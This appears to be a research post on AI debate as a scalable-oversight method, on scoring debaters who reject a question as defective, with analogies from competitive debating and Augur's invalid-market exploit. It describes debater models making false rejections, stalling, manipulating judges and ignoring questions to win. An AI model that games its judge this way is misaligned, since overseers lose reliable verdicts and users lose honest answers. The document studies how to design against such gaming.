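A repaired question removes the defect while changing the original as little as possible. For Einstein, it might be "When did Einstein win his Nobel Prize?", and the answer is that he received the 1921 physics prize in 1922. The asker would probably accept this as what they wanted to know.

The opponent can repair the question to show that it was never defective. If Bob complains that "How many numbers satisfy x⁴ = 1?" could refer to real or complex numbers, Alice can point out that the question comes from a lesson on real numbers. Bob's rejection then fails, because the repaired question only states what the context already implied and Alice's answer of two is unchanged.

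A repair that changes the opponent's answer is different. If Alice has been defending 1925 and now says that Einstein's only prize was for 1921, she has helped the asker but also accepted Bob's point. If she could still win, she could open with any confident answer and correct it only when caught. Irving and colleagues treat a debater who switches answers from Alaska to Hawaii as having lost, and the same principle suggests that the judge should uphold Bob's rejection.

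Bob would do better to repair the question himself. "There was no second prize, and the only one was for 1921" is much more useful than "the question is defective". Because debate training is meant to improve the opening answer, users should eventually see the repaired version too.

The judge has to estimate what the asker would accept, and a debater can exploit this by choosing the repair that makes its own answer correct. Alice might first answer that there are four solutions and then insist that the asker meant complex numbers. The person who wrote the question could settle the matter but is usually unavailable in training, so whoever compiles the questions could record the intended meaning in advance. Some questions can't be repaired without more information from the asker. For the paracetamol question, for example, the best response may be to ask for the child's weight.

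### Comparing the responses

Under the rule Barnes and Christiano adopted for cases like the bald King of France, the judge compares answers and doesn't need a theory of what makes such sentences true or false. Similarly, under the earlier rules from Barnes and colleagues, the judge decides whether a claim is more "accurate and helpful" with an objection attached or on its own.

On a well-posed question, a rejection therefore has to compete with a definite answer. "It depends" may be hard to prove false, but a correct definite answer is just as accurate and more helpful. The comparison works less well if the judge can't tell whether the definite answer is correct, because the rejection can then look like the safer choice.

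Another of the earlier rules would need to change. Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, and therefore to accept any claim both debaters agreed on. If Alice and Bob are debating the year of Einstein's second prize, they agree that there was one, so the judge would have to accept it. Barnes and colleagues argued that it doesn't matter what the judge does when both debaters are lying, as long as honesty wins whenever one debater tries it. But when debaters are assigned answers to an ill-posed question, neither can be honest, so the assumption makes sense only if they may reject the question.

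#### When every statement is true

A rejection can mislead without containing a false claim. Bob might say that many words have several senses, that askers often leave things out, and that experts disagree about definitions. These claims are all true, so Alice can't win by finding a false one.

Barnes and Christiano designed a "meta-debate" for misleading arguments of this kind. In each round, the debaters can also argue about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. Alice can accept all of Bob's general remarks but argue that they don't show that this question lacks an answer. The judge then has to consider only whether Bob's conclusion follows from his remarks.

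Kovařík and Carey proposed a broader kind of meta-debate, in which the debaters argue about whether one of them is behaving fairly, as a possible countermeasure to stalling and manipulation. They warned, however, that it may sometimes be harder to judge than the original question. A dispute about whether Bob is rejecting the question in good faith would be a meta-debate of this kind. He has a motive to reject whenever he is losing, whether or not the question is defective, so the judge would learn little from establishing the motive. It is better to limit the meta-debate to whether the alleged defect exists and changes the answer.

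Even the narrower version can fail when a debater's reasons are hard to express. A reader of the 2020 work suggested that an honest debater facing a suspiciously complicated argument could start a debate about whether it was suspicious. The reply was that an expert may recognise a bad approach only because they have solved many similar problems and this one feels messier than it should. The expert may be right but unable to convince a layperson. A debater might likewise sense that a question is badly framed but be unable to show why, so requiring a demonstration would rule out a valid rejection.

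### Questions that are too hard to settle

The game test from Irving and colleagues, in which Alice says that 100 moves are too few and Bob tries to prove her wrong, tests something other than rejections, though it looks like a test for them. A smaller example from the same paper shows why.

Alice wants the game to end on a high number and Bob wants a low one. They are debating whether the result under perfect play is at most 4, and they may play only two moves. Alice goes first and chooses left or right. If she goes left, Bob can end the game at 7 or 2. If she goes right, he can end it at 4 or continue to a third move, where Alice would choose between 5 and 1.

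Suppose Alice says that two moves can't settle the question because one line of play needs three. Bob can end the game with a result of 2 if she goes left and 4 if she goes right. Either way, he has shown within two moves that the result is at most 4, so her objection fails even though the longer line exists.

Now replace the 4 with a 10. If Alice goes right, Bob can end the game at 10, which doesn't help him, or enter the line they have no time to finish. Alice has shown that two moves are too few, and her plea succeeds. But the question is still well-posed. With a third move, Alice would choose 5, so the result is 5 and the answer to "Is it at most 4?" is no.

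The test therefore shows only that a question can't be resolved within the limit. A longer debate could settle it, whereas no number of moves would reveal the year of Einstein's second prize. Barnes and colleagues found that a puzzle about slinky springs was also well posed but unsuitable for debate. Videos showed what the spring did, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. The judge should keep "we can't settle this here" separate from "this question has no proper answer", because the two claims need different proof and the asker should respond to them differently.

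In some protocols, the judge makes the first of these decisions. In *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), a set of slides, the judge answers a two-choice question but can decline to resolve the debate confidently. Anthropic (2023) described a protocol without imposed rules, in which the debaters learn what convinces the judge while the judge learns which norms lead to accurate verdicts. The judge evaluates the whole argument instead of one disputed point. Anthropic expected this to make debates less brittle but accepted that some questions would take an extreme amount of effort to resolve and that others would perhaps be impossible to resolve.

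A judge that declines to decide doesn't have to say whether the question was hard or defective, so the asker may not learn what to fix. A losing debater could also prefer no decision to a loss. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might stall or create confusion to force a draw, and it wouldn't need to allege a defect in the question to do so.

### Replacing the question with a better one

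If the judge is allowed to prefer a response that changes the question, a debater may start changing questions that have nothing wrong with them. In *Optimal play in human-judged Debate usually won't answer your question*, Collman argued that highly capable debaters would do this routinely.

Suppose a judge cares about the consequences of the verdict, and the question is "What is 2 + 2?" Alice says 4. Bob describes a practical way to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe and argues that rewarding him would be best for the world. The judge has already read Bob's plan, so it will be available whoever wins. But the verdict is also a training signal, so rewarding Bob should produce more information like this. A very capable debater will almost always know something more valuable than the answer to the question it was asked. Bob could add "4" to his plan, but if answers have a length limit,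 even that takes up space he could use for something more valuable.

Collman expected the change to be gradual. Debaters would begin by clarifying questions, then adjust and extend them, and eventually ignore them. The judge is supposed to reward debaters for clarifying and repairing a defective question, so it may be hard to notice when they have gone too far.

One reader objected that the judge can say "4" is the correct answer and still use Bob's plan. Collman replied with an example in which someone in a burning building asks when to have lunch. Alice says there is a fire, and Bob says one o'clock would be best. Hardly anyone would reward Bob, and the judge would want to encourage whatever led Alice to mention the fire.

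The reader also objected that if rewarding non-answers is bad overall, a rational judge should see this and refuse, so the harm must come from judges who are irrational or manipulated. Collman agreed that the harm depends on manipulation but thought the legitimate exceptions would make manipulation harder to detect. If an honest debater sometimes has good reason not to answer, a failure to answer is no longer strong evidence of manipulation.

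This last point applies to every rule that permits rejections, and it applies at much lower levels of ability than Collman's main argument does. The fire is a strong reason to interrupt, but there is nothing wrong with the question about lunch. If the judge asks only which response is more useful, it can't distinguish an important interruption from a valid rejection. Requiring the debater to name a defect in the question separates the two. Bob's plan doesn't show a defect in "What is 2 + 2?", so the judge can refuse to count it as a rejection without deciding how valuable the plan is. The designers could give debaters another way to report emergencies.

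The requirement wouldn't stop a debater from persuading the judge to ignore the rules. Collman considered adding an agent to argue only for following the rules, but thought it would be unreliable. If there were a persuasive argument for following them, the debaters would already expect it and answer the question. Having someone review the judge's decisions would help only until the debaters learned to persuade the reviewer too. Collman thought the problem would be smaller in formats where the judge sees only one narrow part of an argument, since the case for breaking the rules would often be outside that part.

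In practice, restricting debaters to a fixed list of answers would largely stop them from abusing the option to reject a question. But as Collman noted, the restriction could be unsafe when the only safe answer is to point out a misunderstanding in the question. Another commentator reported a similar worry about yes-or-no questions, since the right answer to a complicated one is often "it depends" or "both are wrong".

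### The same debate on two timetables

An invented debate shows how the steps fit together. A traveller asks when the last train to Corley leaves. Alice says 23:10 and Bob says 22:40. Both can see the timetable, and the judge can check any line they quote.

Suppose the same timetable applies every day and the last train leaves at 23:10. Alice gives that time. Bob is losing, so he rejects the question, saying that the answer depends on the day and the traveller hasn't given one. The defect is plausible because many timetables vary by day, but to show it he has to give two days with different last trains, and there aren't any. If he claims that trains stop earlier on Sundays, Alice can quote the line for Sunday. If he says only that timetables often vary, she can agree and point out that this one doesn't. She can also ask a copy of Bob from the start of the debate which days his answer covered,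 and quote the reply if it is "every day". The traveller is better off with "23:10" than with "it depends", and the judge turns the rejection down.

Now suppose the last train leaves at 23:10 from Monday to Saturday and at 22:40 on Sundays. Alice quotes the 23:10 departure, and Bob rejects the question in the same words as before. This time he can name two days on which the last train leaves at different times. Alice might reply that the traveller probably meant a weekday, but nothing in the question supports this. If the traveller had written on a Tuesday and asked about "tonight", the reply would be a good repair and her answer would stand. She could also change her answer to "23:10, or 22:40 on Sundays", which would help the traveller but concede that the day mattered.

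The judge upholds the rejection. A Sunday traveller who trusted Alice's original answer would have missed the train by half an hour. Bob would have helped the traveller most by giving both times in his opening answer instead of waiting until he was losing.

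## How much an upheld or failed rejection should be worth

Asking for proof makes it harder to get a false rejection past the judge, but some will still succeed, so b stays above zero. Under the lenient rules, any b above zero made a false rejection worthwhile for a losing debater. A penalty for failure can change that, but debaters with valid rejections face the same penalty, because the judge will sometimes turn those down too. If the penalty is too high, nobody will point out real defects. The designers therefore have to choose r, the gain from an upheld rejection, together with c, the loss from a failed one.

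The calculations below extend the same illustrative model.

### Making the rejection final

Suppose a rejection ends the debate. If the judge upholds it, the debater scores r. If the judge turns it down, the debater loses c and has no chance to go back to the merits. On a well-posed question, rejecting is then worth

br - (1 - b)c.

Arguing the merits is still worth 2p - 1, so the debater does better by rejecting when

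p < [1 + br - (1 - b)c] / 2.

If an upheld rejection counts as a draw (r = 0) and a failed one as an ordinary loss (c = 1), the condition simplifies to p < b/2. With b at 0.2, only a debater with less than a 10% chance of winning would reject a sound question, whereas the lenient rules gave every debater below 50% a reason to. If an upheld rejection counts as a win (r = 1), the condition becomes p < b, which raises the threshold to 20%.

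Neither rule deters a debater that has no chance on the merits, perhaps because it has to defend an obviously wrong answer. It expects to score -1 anyway, so it risks nothing by rejecting. To deter it, the rules must make rejecting worth less than -1, which requires

c > (1 + br) / (1 - b).

The right-hand side is greater than 1 whenever b is above zero, so a failed rejection must carry a larger penalty than an ordinary loss. With b at 0.2, c must exceed 1.25 if an upheld rejection counts as a draw, 1.375 if it counts as half a win, and 1.5 if it counts as a full win.

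Penalties of this size are easy to implement. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge's votes give each player a reward between 0 and 1, so an ordinary loss earns 0 and a c of 1.5 would mean a reward of -0.25. They already used a harsher penalty, a reward of -1, for players that failed to put their hidden reasoning in the right format. That corresponds to a c of 3.

In a zero-sum game, Alice gains whatever Bob loses. If Bob's failed rejection earns her a higher score than an ordinary win, she may learn to make a sound question look doubtful so that he rejects it. Capping her gain at 1 would remove this incentive, though the game would no longer be strictly zero-sum.

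### Making a valid rejection worthwhile

Now suppose the question is ill-posed and the debaters are evenly matched. Each has a 50% chance of winning on the merits, which is worth 0. A valid rejection is worth ar - (1 - a)c, so it pays only if

ar > (1 - a)c.

Scoring an upheld rejection as a draw (r = 0) is never enough, because the left-hand side is then 0, while the right-hand side is positive unless the judge recognises every valid rejection. If a is 0.8 and a failed rejection counts as an ordinary loss, an honest debater loses 0.2 on average by rejecting the question. It would still reject the question if its chance of winning on the merits were below 40%, but in a closer debate neither side would mention the defect.

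Evenly matched debaters are the hardest case. If Alice is ahead, Bob is behind and has more to gain from rejecting the question, so a rule that works for evenly matched debaters also gives at least one debater a reason to reject in any other debate.

To deter the hopeless debater and still reward the honest one, c must satisfy

(1 + br) / (1 - b) < c < ar / (1 - a).

Some value of c fits between these limits only if a is greater than b and

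r > (1 - a) / (a - b).

It seems sensible not to let r exceed 1. A debater that is certain to win then can't gain by rejecting, however gullible the judge becomes. With that cap, the condition on the judge is

a > (1 + b) / 2.

This is fairly demanding. If b is 0.2, the judge must uphold more than 60% of valid rejections. Even a judge that never upholds a false rejection must uphold more than half of the valid ones.

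The table uses a judge with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. A rule works if the third column is below -1 and the fourth is above 0.

| Gain if upheld (r) | Loss if failed (c) | Hopeless debater rejecting a sound question | Even debater rejecting an ill-posed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | -0.8 | -0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | -0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0 | 1.5 | -1.2 | -0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | -1.1 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 2 | -1.4 | +0.4 |

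With r at 0.5 and c at 1.5, a hopeless debater averages -1.1 by rejecting, which is worse than losing. An honest debater averages +0.1, which is better than arguing over a defective question. Setting r at 1 and c at 2 leaves more room for error on both sides, but the honest debater loses twice the usual amount in one case out of five.

If a falls to 0.55 and b stays at 0.2, no pair of r and c works. Even with r at its maximum of 1, c would have to be above 1.5 to deter the hopeless debater and below about 1.22 to leave the honest one better off. A designer with a judge like this has to improve the judge or change the structure of the game.

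### When a debater is unsure about the question

The table assumes the debater knows whether the question is sound, but usually it will have only a rough idea. Let q be the debater's probability that the question is ill-posed. With r at 0.5 and c at 1.5, rejecting is worth 0.1q - 1.1(1 - q), or 1.2q - 1.1. An even debater should therefore reject only if q is above about 0.92. This is similar to the confidence thresholds used to train models to abstain.

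A hopeless debater compares the same amount with -1, so it should reject if q is above about 0.08. The penalty therefore deters this debater only when it is nearly sure the question is sound. Most questions are worded loosely enough that a losing debater could give them a 10% chance of being defective.

Setting r at 1 and c at 2 brings the two thresholds closer together, at 78% for the even debater and 22% for the hopeless one. Raising the penalty alone helps less. With r at 0.5 and c at 1.9, the hopeless debater needs to be 29% sure and the even debater almost 99% sure. Few honest rejections would meet that higher threshold.

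### Published rewards with a tie or a concession

Published debate rewards rarely include anything between winning and losing. Anthropic's 2023 agenda allowed debates to go undecided if neither side made a complete and convincing case, but its training runs did not reward that outcome. The winner received the difference between the judge model's raw scores for the two answers, and the loser received the negative of that difference. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic could agree with the proposer, so both could win or both could lose. But those experiments did not train the debaters, so they can't show what debaters would have learned from having that option.

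The most explicit rule is in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a theoretical essay that scores a debate turn by turn. If the judge finds a debater's latest argument a decisive answer to the previous one, that debater gets +1 and its opponent gets -2. Conceding or saying something unconvincing scores 0. In the essay's example, someone asks what to do with $100. One AI system suggests a kitten. The other objects that the asker might have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and recommends donuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge, so the first system gets -2 and the second gets +1. The first system replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. This also convinces the judge, so the scores reverse, and the second system concedes.

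The penalty is 2 because, with a penalty of 1, a debater would gain points on average by making one more dishonest reply. Suppose the debate has a 10% chance of ending after each turn. The reply would earn 1 point immediately and lose 1 point only if the debate continued and the opponent refuted it, so the expected loss would be at most 0.9 points. With a penalty of 2, a debater should attack only if it thinks the attack is at least twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted.

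These are the values in the last row of the table, but the concession makes an important difference. A beaten debater can stop at no further cost, so a false rejection has to be better than 0 instead of better than -1. The small model can include this. If conceding costs x, a debater with no chance on the merits will concede instead of rejecting a sound question when

c > (x + br) / (1 - b).

When x is 0.5, a scoring rule exists even for the judge with a = 0.55 and b = 0.2. If r and c are both 1, a valid rejection is worth +0.1 and a false one is worth -0.6, which is worse than conceding.

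The drawback of a small penalty for conceding is that a debater risks less by opening with a wrong answer, which training is supposed to discourage. In the discussion of *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a reader also pointed out that a debater that sees a dishonest opening might concede instead of exposing it, because exposing it risks losing 2 points to a dishonest reply. The same reader argued that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's opinion can make honesty the only stable outcome. The essay was later amended to acknowledge that it gives little reason to prefer its rule to zero-sum scoring.

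### Letting both debaters reject the question

Suppose the opponent may agree with a rejection, and both debaters score 0 if it does. One might expect debaters to use this to escape hard questions together. But if Bob rejects a sound question, Alice does better by contesting the rejection. In a zero-sum game with r at 0.5 and c at 1.5, contesting it is worth

(1 - b)c - br = 1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1

to her, while agreeing is worth 0. She doesn't even need to know the answer to the original question, because she only has to show that it has one. As long as b is below 0.75, she prefers to contest.

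If the question is defective and a is 0.8, contesting is worth -0.1 to Alice, so she prefers to agree. Her agreement is informative because she agrees only when she expects the judge to side with Bob. It also means the judge doesn't have to rule.

The rule slightly discourages Bob from rejecting, since a valid rejection now earns him 0, the same as arguing the merits against an even opponent. A small transfer from Alice to Bob when she agrees would fix this, and she would accept any transfer below 0.1. But all of this depends on a judge that recognises valid rejections. If a is below 0.75, or if an upheld rejection is only a draw, Alice gains by denying a defect that she can see.

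Rewarding both debaters for agreeing would be a mistake. Kenton and colleagues trained one model to play both roles, and such a model could earn the reward on every question by always agreeing with itself. Frequent agreement would also weaken training. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* notes that early resignations leave less data from the later parts of a debate. Similarly, debaters that seldom contest a rejection would get little practice at exposing a false one.

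### Making both debaters lose

A harsher rule gives both debaters -1 when the judge upholds a rejection. This stops a losing debater from escaping with a draw, but it also stops honest rejections, because a debater with an even chance on the merits would be trading an expected score of 0 for a certain loss. The rule also hurts the debater with the right answer. If Alice is certain to win on the merits and Bob rejects the question anyway, a judge with b at 0.2 reduces her expected score from 1 to 0.6.

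*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes an argument by Kovařík against penalising both sides for an inconclusive debate. A debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but has a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss -1, and the debater's chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% whenever the judge is not confused. If confusion means a draw, speaking up is worth +0.09. If confusion means that both lose, it is worth -0.01, so the debater keeps quiet. Valid rejections will often be hard to explain too.

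A shared penalty works better against silence. The designers could mix in questions they know are ill-posed and give both debaters -1 if neither rejects one. If a quarter of the ill-posed questions are planted this way and the debaters can't tell which, an even debater who stays silent about a defect scores -0.25 on average. Then r = 1 and c = 1.6 work even for the judge with a = 0.55. A valid rejection is worth -0.17, which is better than silence, and a hopeless debater's false rejection is worth -1.08. But if the planted questions look artificial, the model may learn to reject only those and stay silent about the defects in ordinary ones.

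### Charging a fee

Barnes and Christiano used a small score deduction to prevent a different kind of abuse. In their protocol, debaters choose which part of an argument to examine next, and a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question so that the debate never reached a point the judge could settle. Debaters therefore have to give up a small part of their score to choose. After each round, both say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater gives up the points and chooses. If both are, the choice goes to one of them at random.

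A small penalty is enough to discourage a move that only causes delay, but a false rejection gains a debater more than delay. Under the lenient rules, a debater who would otherwise lose gains b on average by rejecting. If b is 0.2, a penalty of 0.01 barely reduces that gain, and the penalty would have to exceed 0.2 to discourage the move.

A fee can work well if the debater pays it only when the rejection fails, and the debate then continues on the merits. Call the fee k. A hopeless debater whose rejection fails loses k and then the debate as well, so the failure costs it 1 + k in total. An even debater whose valid rejection fails loses k but still has an even chance afterwards. The same fee is therefore a much bigger threat to the debater that is using the rejection to escape. The conditions are

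b(1 + r) / (1 - b) < k < ar / (1 - a).

Setting r = 0.5 and k = 0.5 is enough for the judge with a = 0.55 and b = 0.2. The hopeless debater gets -1.1 and the honest one +0.05, although no final rejection worked with this judge. Charging the fee for valid rejections too would make this impossible at r = 0.5, because the fee would have to be above 0.3 to deter the hopeless debater and below 0.275 to leave the honest one better off.

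The honest debater can easily lose this gain, though. After the judge turns down a valid rejection, the debater has to defend an answer to a question it has just called defective, which may damage its credibility. If its chance of winning on the merits falls from 50% to below about 44%, it would have done better not to reject the question. The judge also has to decide both the rejection and the merits, which takes longer than if the ruling on the rejection were final.

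### Allowing rejections only at the start

Another option is to accept rejections only in the opening statement, before either debater knows how the debate is going. If both expect an even chance of winning, arguing the merits is worth 0 to each, and a much smaller penalty deters false rejections. The penalty c then only has to exceed br / (1 - b), which is 0.125 when r is 0.5 and b is 0.2. With c at 0.5, a false rejection is worth -0.3 and a valid one is worth +0.05, even if a is only 0.55. If a judge upholds valid rejections more often than false ones, some penalty will deter false rejections while keeping valid ones worthwhile.

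In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the honest agent did better once the liar had to commit itself, which gives some support for an early deadline. They explain that declaring an argument in advance reduces the number of arguments the debate has to cover. An opening rejection does the same, because the opponent can spend the whole debate on one alleged defect.

The small penalty is enough only if debaters don't know at the start that they are likely to lose. If the experimenter assigns the answers, the debater given the wrong one may know immediately. A debater that chooses its own answer may also know it can't solve the problem. The solver that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic declared problems flawed in its opening solution, so a deadline would not have stopped it. In these cases, c has to exceed 1.375 again, as it does for any final rejection with the same r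 and b.

A deadline also prevents a debater from rejecting a question if it discovers the defect only while building its case, as Barnes and colleagues did with some of their physics puzzles. The rules could allow late rejections with a larger penalty, perhaps one that applies only if the rejection fails.

### How far to trust the numbers

The model treats a and b as fixed, but self-play can raise b. The judge's behaviour can also change, even if nobody updates the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, the judge's visible responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and its evaluation became more superficial. A rule that works at the start of training can therefore stop working later. With r at 0.5 and c at 1.5, a final rejection becomes attractive to a debater who would otherwise lose once b rises above 0.25, and with r at 1 and c at 2, the threshold is one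 third. The designers would need to keep measuring b on questions they know to be sound.

The opponent's arguments can also lower b. In the three model pairings where *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found a benefit, adding a critic reduced the judge's rate of endorsing wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left its rate of rejecting right ones roughly unchanged. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference to accuracy, and the judge did much less checking of its own when a critic was present.

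Raising a may be harder. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge may have been too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy. A debater could likewise recognise a defect but fail to convince the judge of it.

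Rewards derived from theory may also fail to produce the intended behaviour. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language-model agents to play prover-estimator debate with rewards carefully matched to the theory, and they still describe the result as incentive misalignment.

Finally, the model assumes that debaters maximize their average score. Some training methods use only which of two attempts scored higher, not by how much. With a at 0.8, r at 0.5 and c at 1.5, an honest rejection scores better on average than arguing the merits against an even opponent. But it scores higher in only 40% of direct comparisons, because an upheld rejection beats a loss but not a win, and a failed one beats neither. A method that uses only those comparisons would train the debater not to point out the defect.

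## How competitive debating and prediction markets score the same move

People have scored moves like question rejection for years in contests where both sides try hard to win. In competitive debating, one team can claim that the other has misread the motion, which is the statement under debate. In a prediction market, people bet on the answer to a question, which sometimes turns out to have no clear answer. In both settings, someone may object honestly or because they expect to lose.

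### British Parliamentary debate

British Parliamentary debate has four teams, two for the motion and two against. The first speaker in favour, the Prime Minister, defines the motion, and everyone then debates the motion as defined. A Prime Minister can abuse this by choosing a definition that is easy to defend, which debaters call squirrelling. If the motion is "This House would allow prisoners to vote", the Prime Minister might define it as giving the vote only to prisoners in the last week of their sentence.

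WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), the guide for the World Universities Debating Championships, allows a challenge to a definition only if the definition contradicts the literal words of the motion or excludes a large number of the cases they cover. The Opposition Leader, who speaks second, must make the challenge and explain what is wrong, either in that speech or in a short interjection during the Prime Minister's. Judges are not supposed to attack a definition themselves.

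A definition is not invalid just because it is vague, and the Opposition should ask what it means. In one of WUDC's examples, the Prime Minister doesn't specify that only adult prisoners will vote, so the Opposition Leader assumes that imprisoned children will vote too and attacks that. The judge should reject the assumption as unreasonable, give the team no credit, and perhaps penalise it for a frivolous challenge.

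A failed challenge has no fixed penalty. Its main effect is to leave the team less of a seven-minute speech for arguing about the motion. To keep a case on the merits if the challenge fails, the team can add "even-if" arguments, which show that the Prime Minister's case fails even on the Prime Minister's own definition. The time spent this way works like a penalty for a failed rejection, except that the team loses the time even if the challenge succeeds.

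Later speakers may reopen the definition only in extreme cases, such as when one side's position is true by definition or impossible to argue. Judges then assess each team's contribution based on the state of the debate when that team spoke. AI debates could use a similar rule for late rejections of the question, so that debaters keep some credit for good arguments made before anyone noticed the defect.

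### World Schools debate

World Schools debates have two teams of three speakers, the proposition and the opposition. Under the World Schools Debating Championships' *Tournament Committee and Debate Rules* (2025), the proposition must choose a definition that an ordinary intelligent person would accept. If the first opposition speaker does not challenge it, the opposition has accepted it and cannot challenge it later unless the proposition significantly changes it. The proposition faces the same deadline if the opposition offers a new definition. These deadlines stop a team from waiting to object to the wording until after its arguments have failed.

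If the proposition defines the motion unreasonably, the opposition can accept the definition, challenge it and offer a replacement, challenge it while adding arguments that hold even if the original definition stands, or broaden the debate back to the words of the motion. According to the World Schools Debating Championships' *Speakers' Briefing*, any speaker can broaden the debate, but a challenge must come in the first opposition speech. A failed challenge lowers the opposition's mark for strategy and a successful one lowers the proposition's, but neither automatically decides the debate.

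The direct penalty is small. Judges mark each main speech from 60 to 80, with 12 to 16 of those points for strategy, so a lower strategy mark can take at most four points off a speech. A team that challenges without even-if arguments risks much more. It ignores the proposition's case and argues against its own version of the motion, so if the judges side with the proposition, much of what the team said is irrelevant.

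This risk also discourages valid challenges. Stockley's guide to World Schools debating, *Defining Motions & Constructing Cases*, advises the opposition to consider accepting a borderline definition if the judges might side with the proposition. He describes a national final on whether "we need a world government" in which the proposition argued only for a stronger version of the International Criminal Court. The opposition knew this was not a world government, but debated it anyway to avoid an argument about definitions in front of several hundred guests.

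A challenge to a definition can succeed when the defect is easy to show. In a 1995 semi-final on whether extremism is the catalyst for progress, the proposition defined extremists as radical groups that contribute to the advancement of society, which made the motion true by definition. The first opposition speaker pointed this out, and her team won unanimously. Stockley says judges should decide a challenge on the arguments they hear, whatever they think of the definition. A team can therefore lose a valid challenge by explaining it badly, though a bizarre definition needs less explanation.

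### Cases that leave nothing to argue

In some American parliamentary debates, the Government team has much more freedom to choose what to debate. An older guide from California State University, Northridge (CSUN) describes motions that the Government may interpret almost any way it likes. For example, the Government could use "Thou shalt not kill" to introduce a case for gun control. The danger is that it will choose a case nobody can oppose.

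The guide gives the Opposition three reasons to object to a case. The case may be a truism that no honest, thinking person would oppose, such as "Racism is bad". It may be true by definition, such as "Bill Clinton is the best Democratic president since 1981" when he was the only one. Or it may require specialist knowledge, such as the flight characteristics of a particular military aircraft.

The Leader of the Opposition must explain the objection and may then change the case to make it debatable. If the Government accepts the change, the debate continues. If it refuses, the judge decides the whole round on whether the original case was acceptable. The Government loses if the case was unacceptable; otherwise, the Opposition presumably loses. In a more recent guide, NYU PDU, New York University's parliamentary debating club, tells judges to keep such disputes to a minimum unless they are needed.

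If the objection comes with a proposed repair, a Government team that expects the judge to agree with the objection does better to accept the change and debate the new case. But letting the objection decide the whole round does not deter a team that is certain to lose anyway from objecting, just as an ordinary loss does not deter an AI debater with no chance of winning.

### Topicality in policy debate

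In American policy debate, the affirmative team proposes a plan that is supposed to fall under an official resolution. The negative team can argue that it does not, an objection called topicality. This protects the negative team from having to answer a plan it had no reason to prepare for.

The dispute is partly about how strong the objection must be. The *Glossary of Debate Terms* from NAUDL, an association of urban debate leagues, describes a standard that negative teams prefer, called competing interpretations. Under this standard, the negative should win the round if it shows that its interpretation of the resolution is even slightly better and that the plan doesn't meet it. This makes topicality attractive to a team that has no good answer to the plan, because a small advantage on a question of wording is enough to win the round. Affirmative teams can reply that topicality should not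 decide the round at all, and the textbook *Code of the Debater* gives reasons for this view.

Debaters can also dispute the penalty for a failed topicality argument. NCFCA (2025), an American debate league, lets them persuade the judge to use any reasonable method of deciding a round. An affirmative team could argue that the negative should lose for raising topicality wrongly, because answering a baseless objection takes time away from defending the plan. The negative could reply that this would make teams afraid to raise valid objections. If the judge decides between these arguments only at the end, neither team knows the penalty when the negative chooses whether to object. NCFCA tells judges to ignore any completely new line of argument in the closing speeches, so the negative cannot wait until then to raise topicality.

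### How traders profited from invalid questions

Augur is a prediction market built on the Ethereum blockchain. Anyone can write a question and open a market on it, and traders buy shares in the possible answers. After the event, holders of Augur's own token report either the correct answer or that the market is invalid. Under the platform's white paper, *Augur* (2015, later revised), a market is invalid if none of the listed answers is correct or if the wording is ambiguous or subjective.

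In the first version of Augur, launched in 2018, traders could not bet on Invalid, according to the user guide *Getting Started*. If reporters declared a market invalid, shares in every answer paid the same amount. Refunds might have been fairer. According to the guide's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Augur did not offer them because people could trade shares outside Augur, so its software could not determine what each holder had paid.

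The equal payout favoured whoever held the least likely answer. Suppose traders are betting on an event that almost certainly won't happen. A Yes share costs 5 cents, a No share costs 95 cents, and the correct one pays a dollar. If reporters declare the market invalid, both pay 50 cents, so the Yes holder gets back ten times the stake and the No holder loses almost half. Even if the event is impossible, buying Yes is profitable on average whenever the chance of an invalid ruling is above 10%. The lenient rules for AI debate create the same incentive.

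Some people wrote defective questions to exploit this. In March 2019, The Next Web described a market meant to cover the whole month that expired a few hours before the month ended. Attackers could bet on an impossible answer and then vote to declare the market invalid. Binance Research called this a "design flaw attack" in *Augur design flaws*. In an example reported in CryptoSlate's *Binance uncovers design flaw attack for Augur prediction markets*, an invalid ruling would have cost people who bet on the most likely answer 46% of their money, while a bet on a less likely answer would have gained 65%.

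Augur did penalize people who created invalid markets. They had to deposit a validity bond, which they lost if the market was ruled invalid. But Binance Research found the bond low enough that people could keep creating bogus markets at a fixed cost, while the possible profit grew with the amount other traders bet. Joey Krug, one of Augur's founders, told BreakerMag that the bond was supposed to rise after an invalid ruling, but a bug had prevented this (*Core Developer Says Augur’s Working on a Fix for Invalid Market Scam*).

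It is unclear how common successful attacks were. A user quoted in CryptoGlobe's *Augur is being gamed by malicious actors placing bets on impossible outcomes* (2019) complained that people could use almost any character in a question to invalidate it. Krug replied that one person had created nearly all the deliberately confusing markets. CryptoSlate noted that the only earlier example Binance Research cited had resolved normally, despite its vague wording and possibly conflicting dates.

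### Betting on invalidity directly

Augur's second version, launched in 2020, let traders buy Invalid as an answer. Its developers announced the change in April 2019, according to The Block's *Augur v2 introduces new features* (2019). An unlikely answer no longer pays out just because the question is defective. Traders who want to profit from an invalid ruling have to buy Invalid shares, and they lose what they paid for them if Augur's reporters find the question valid.

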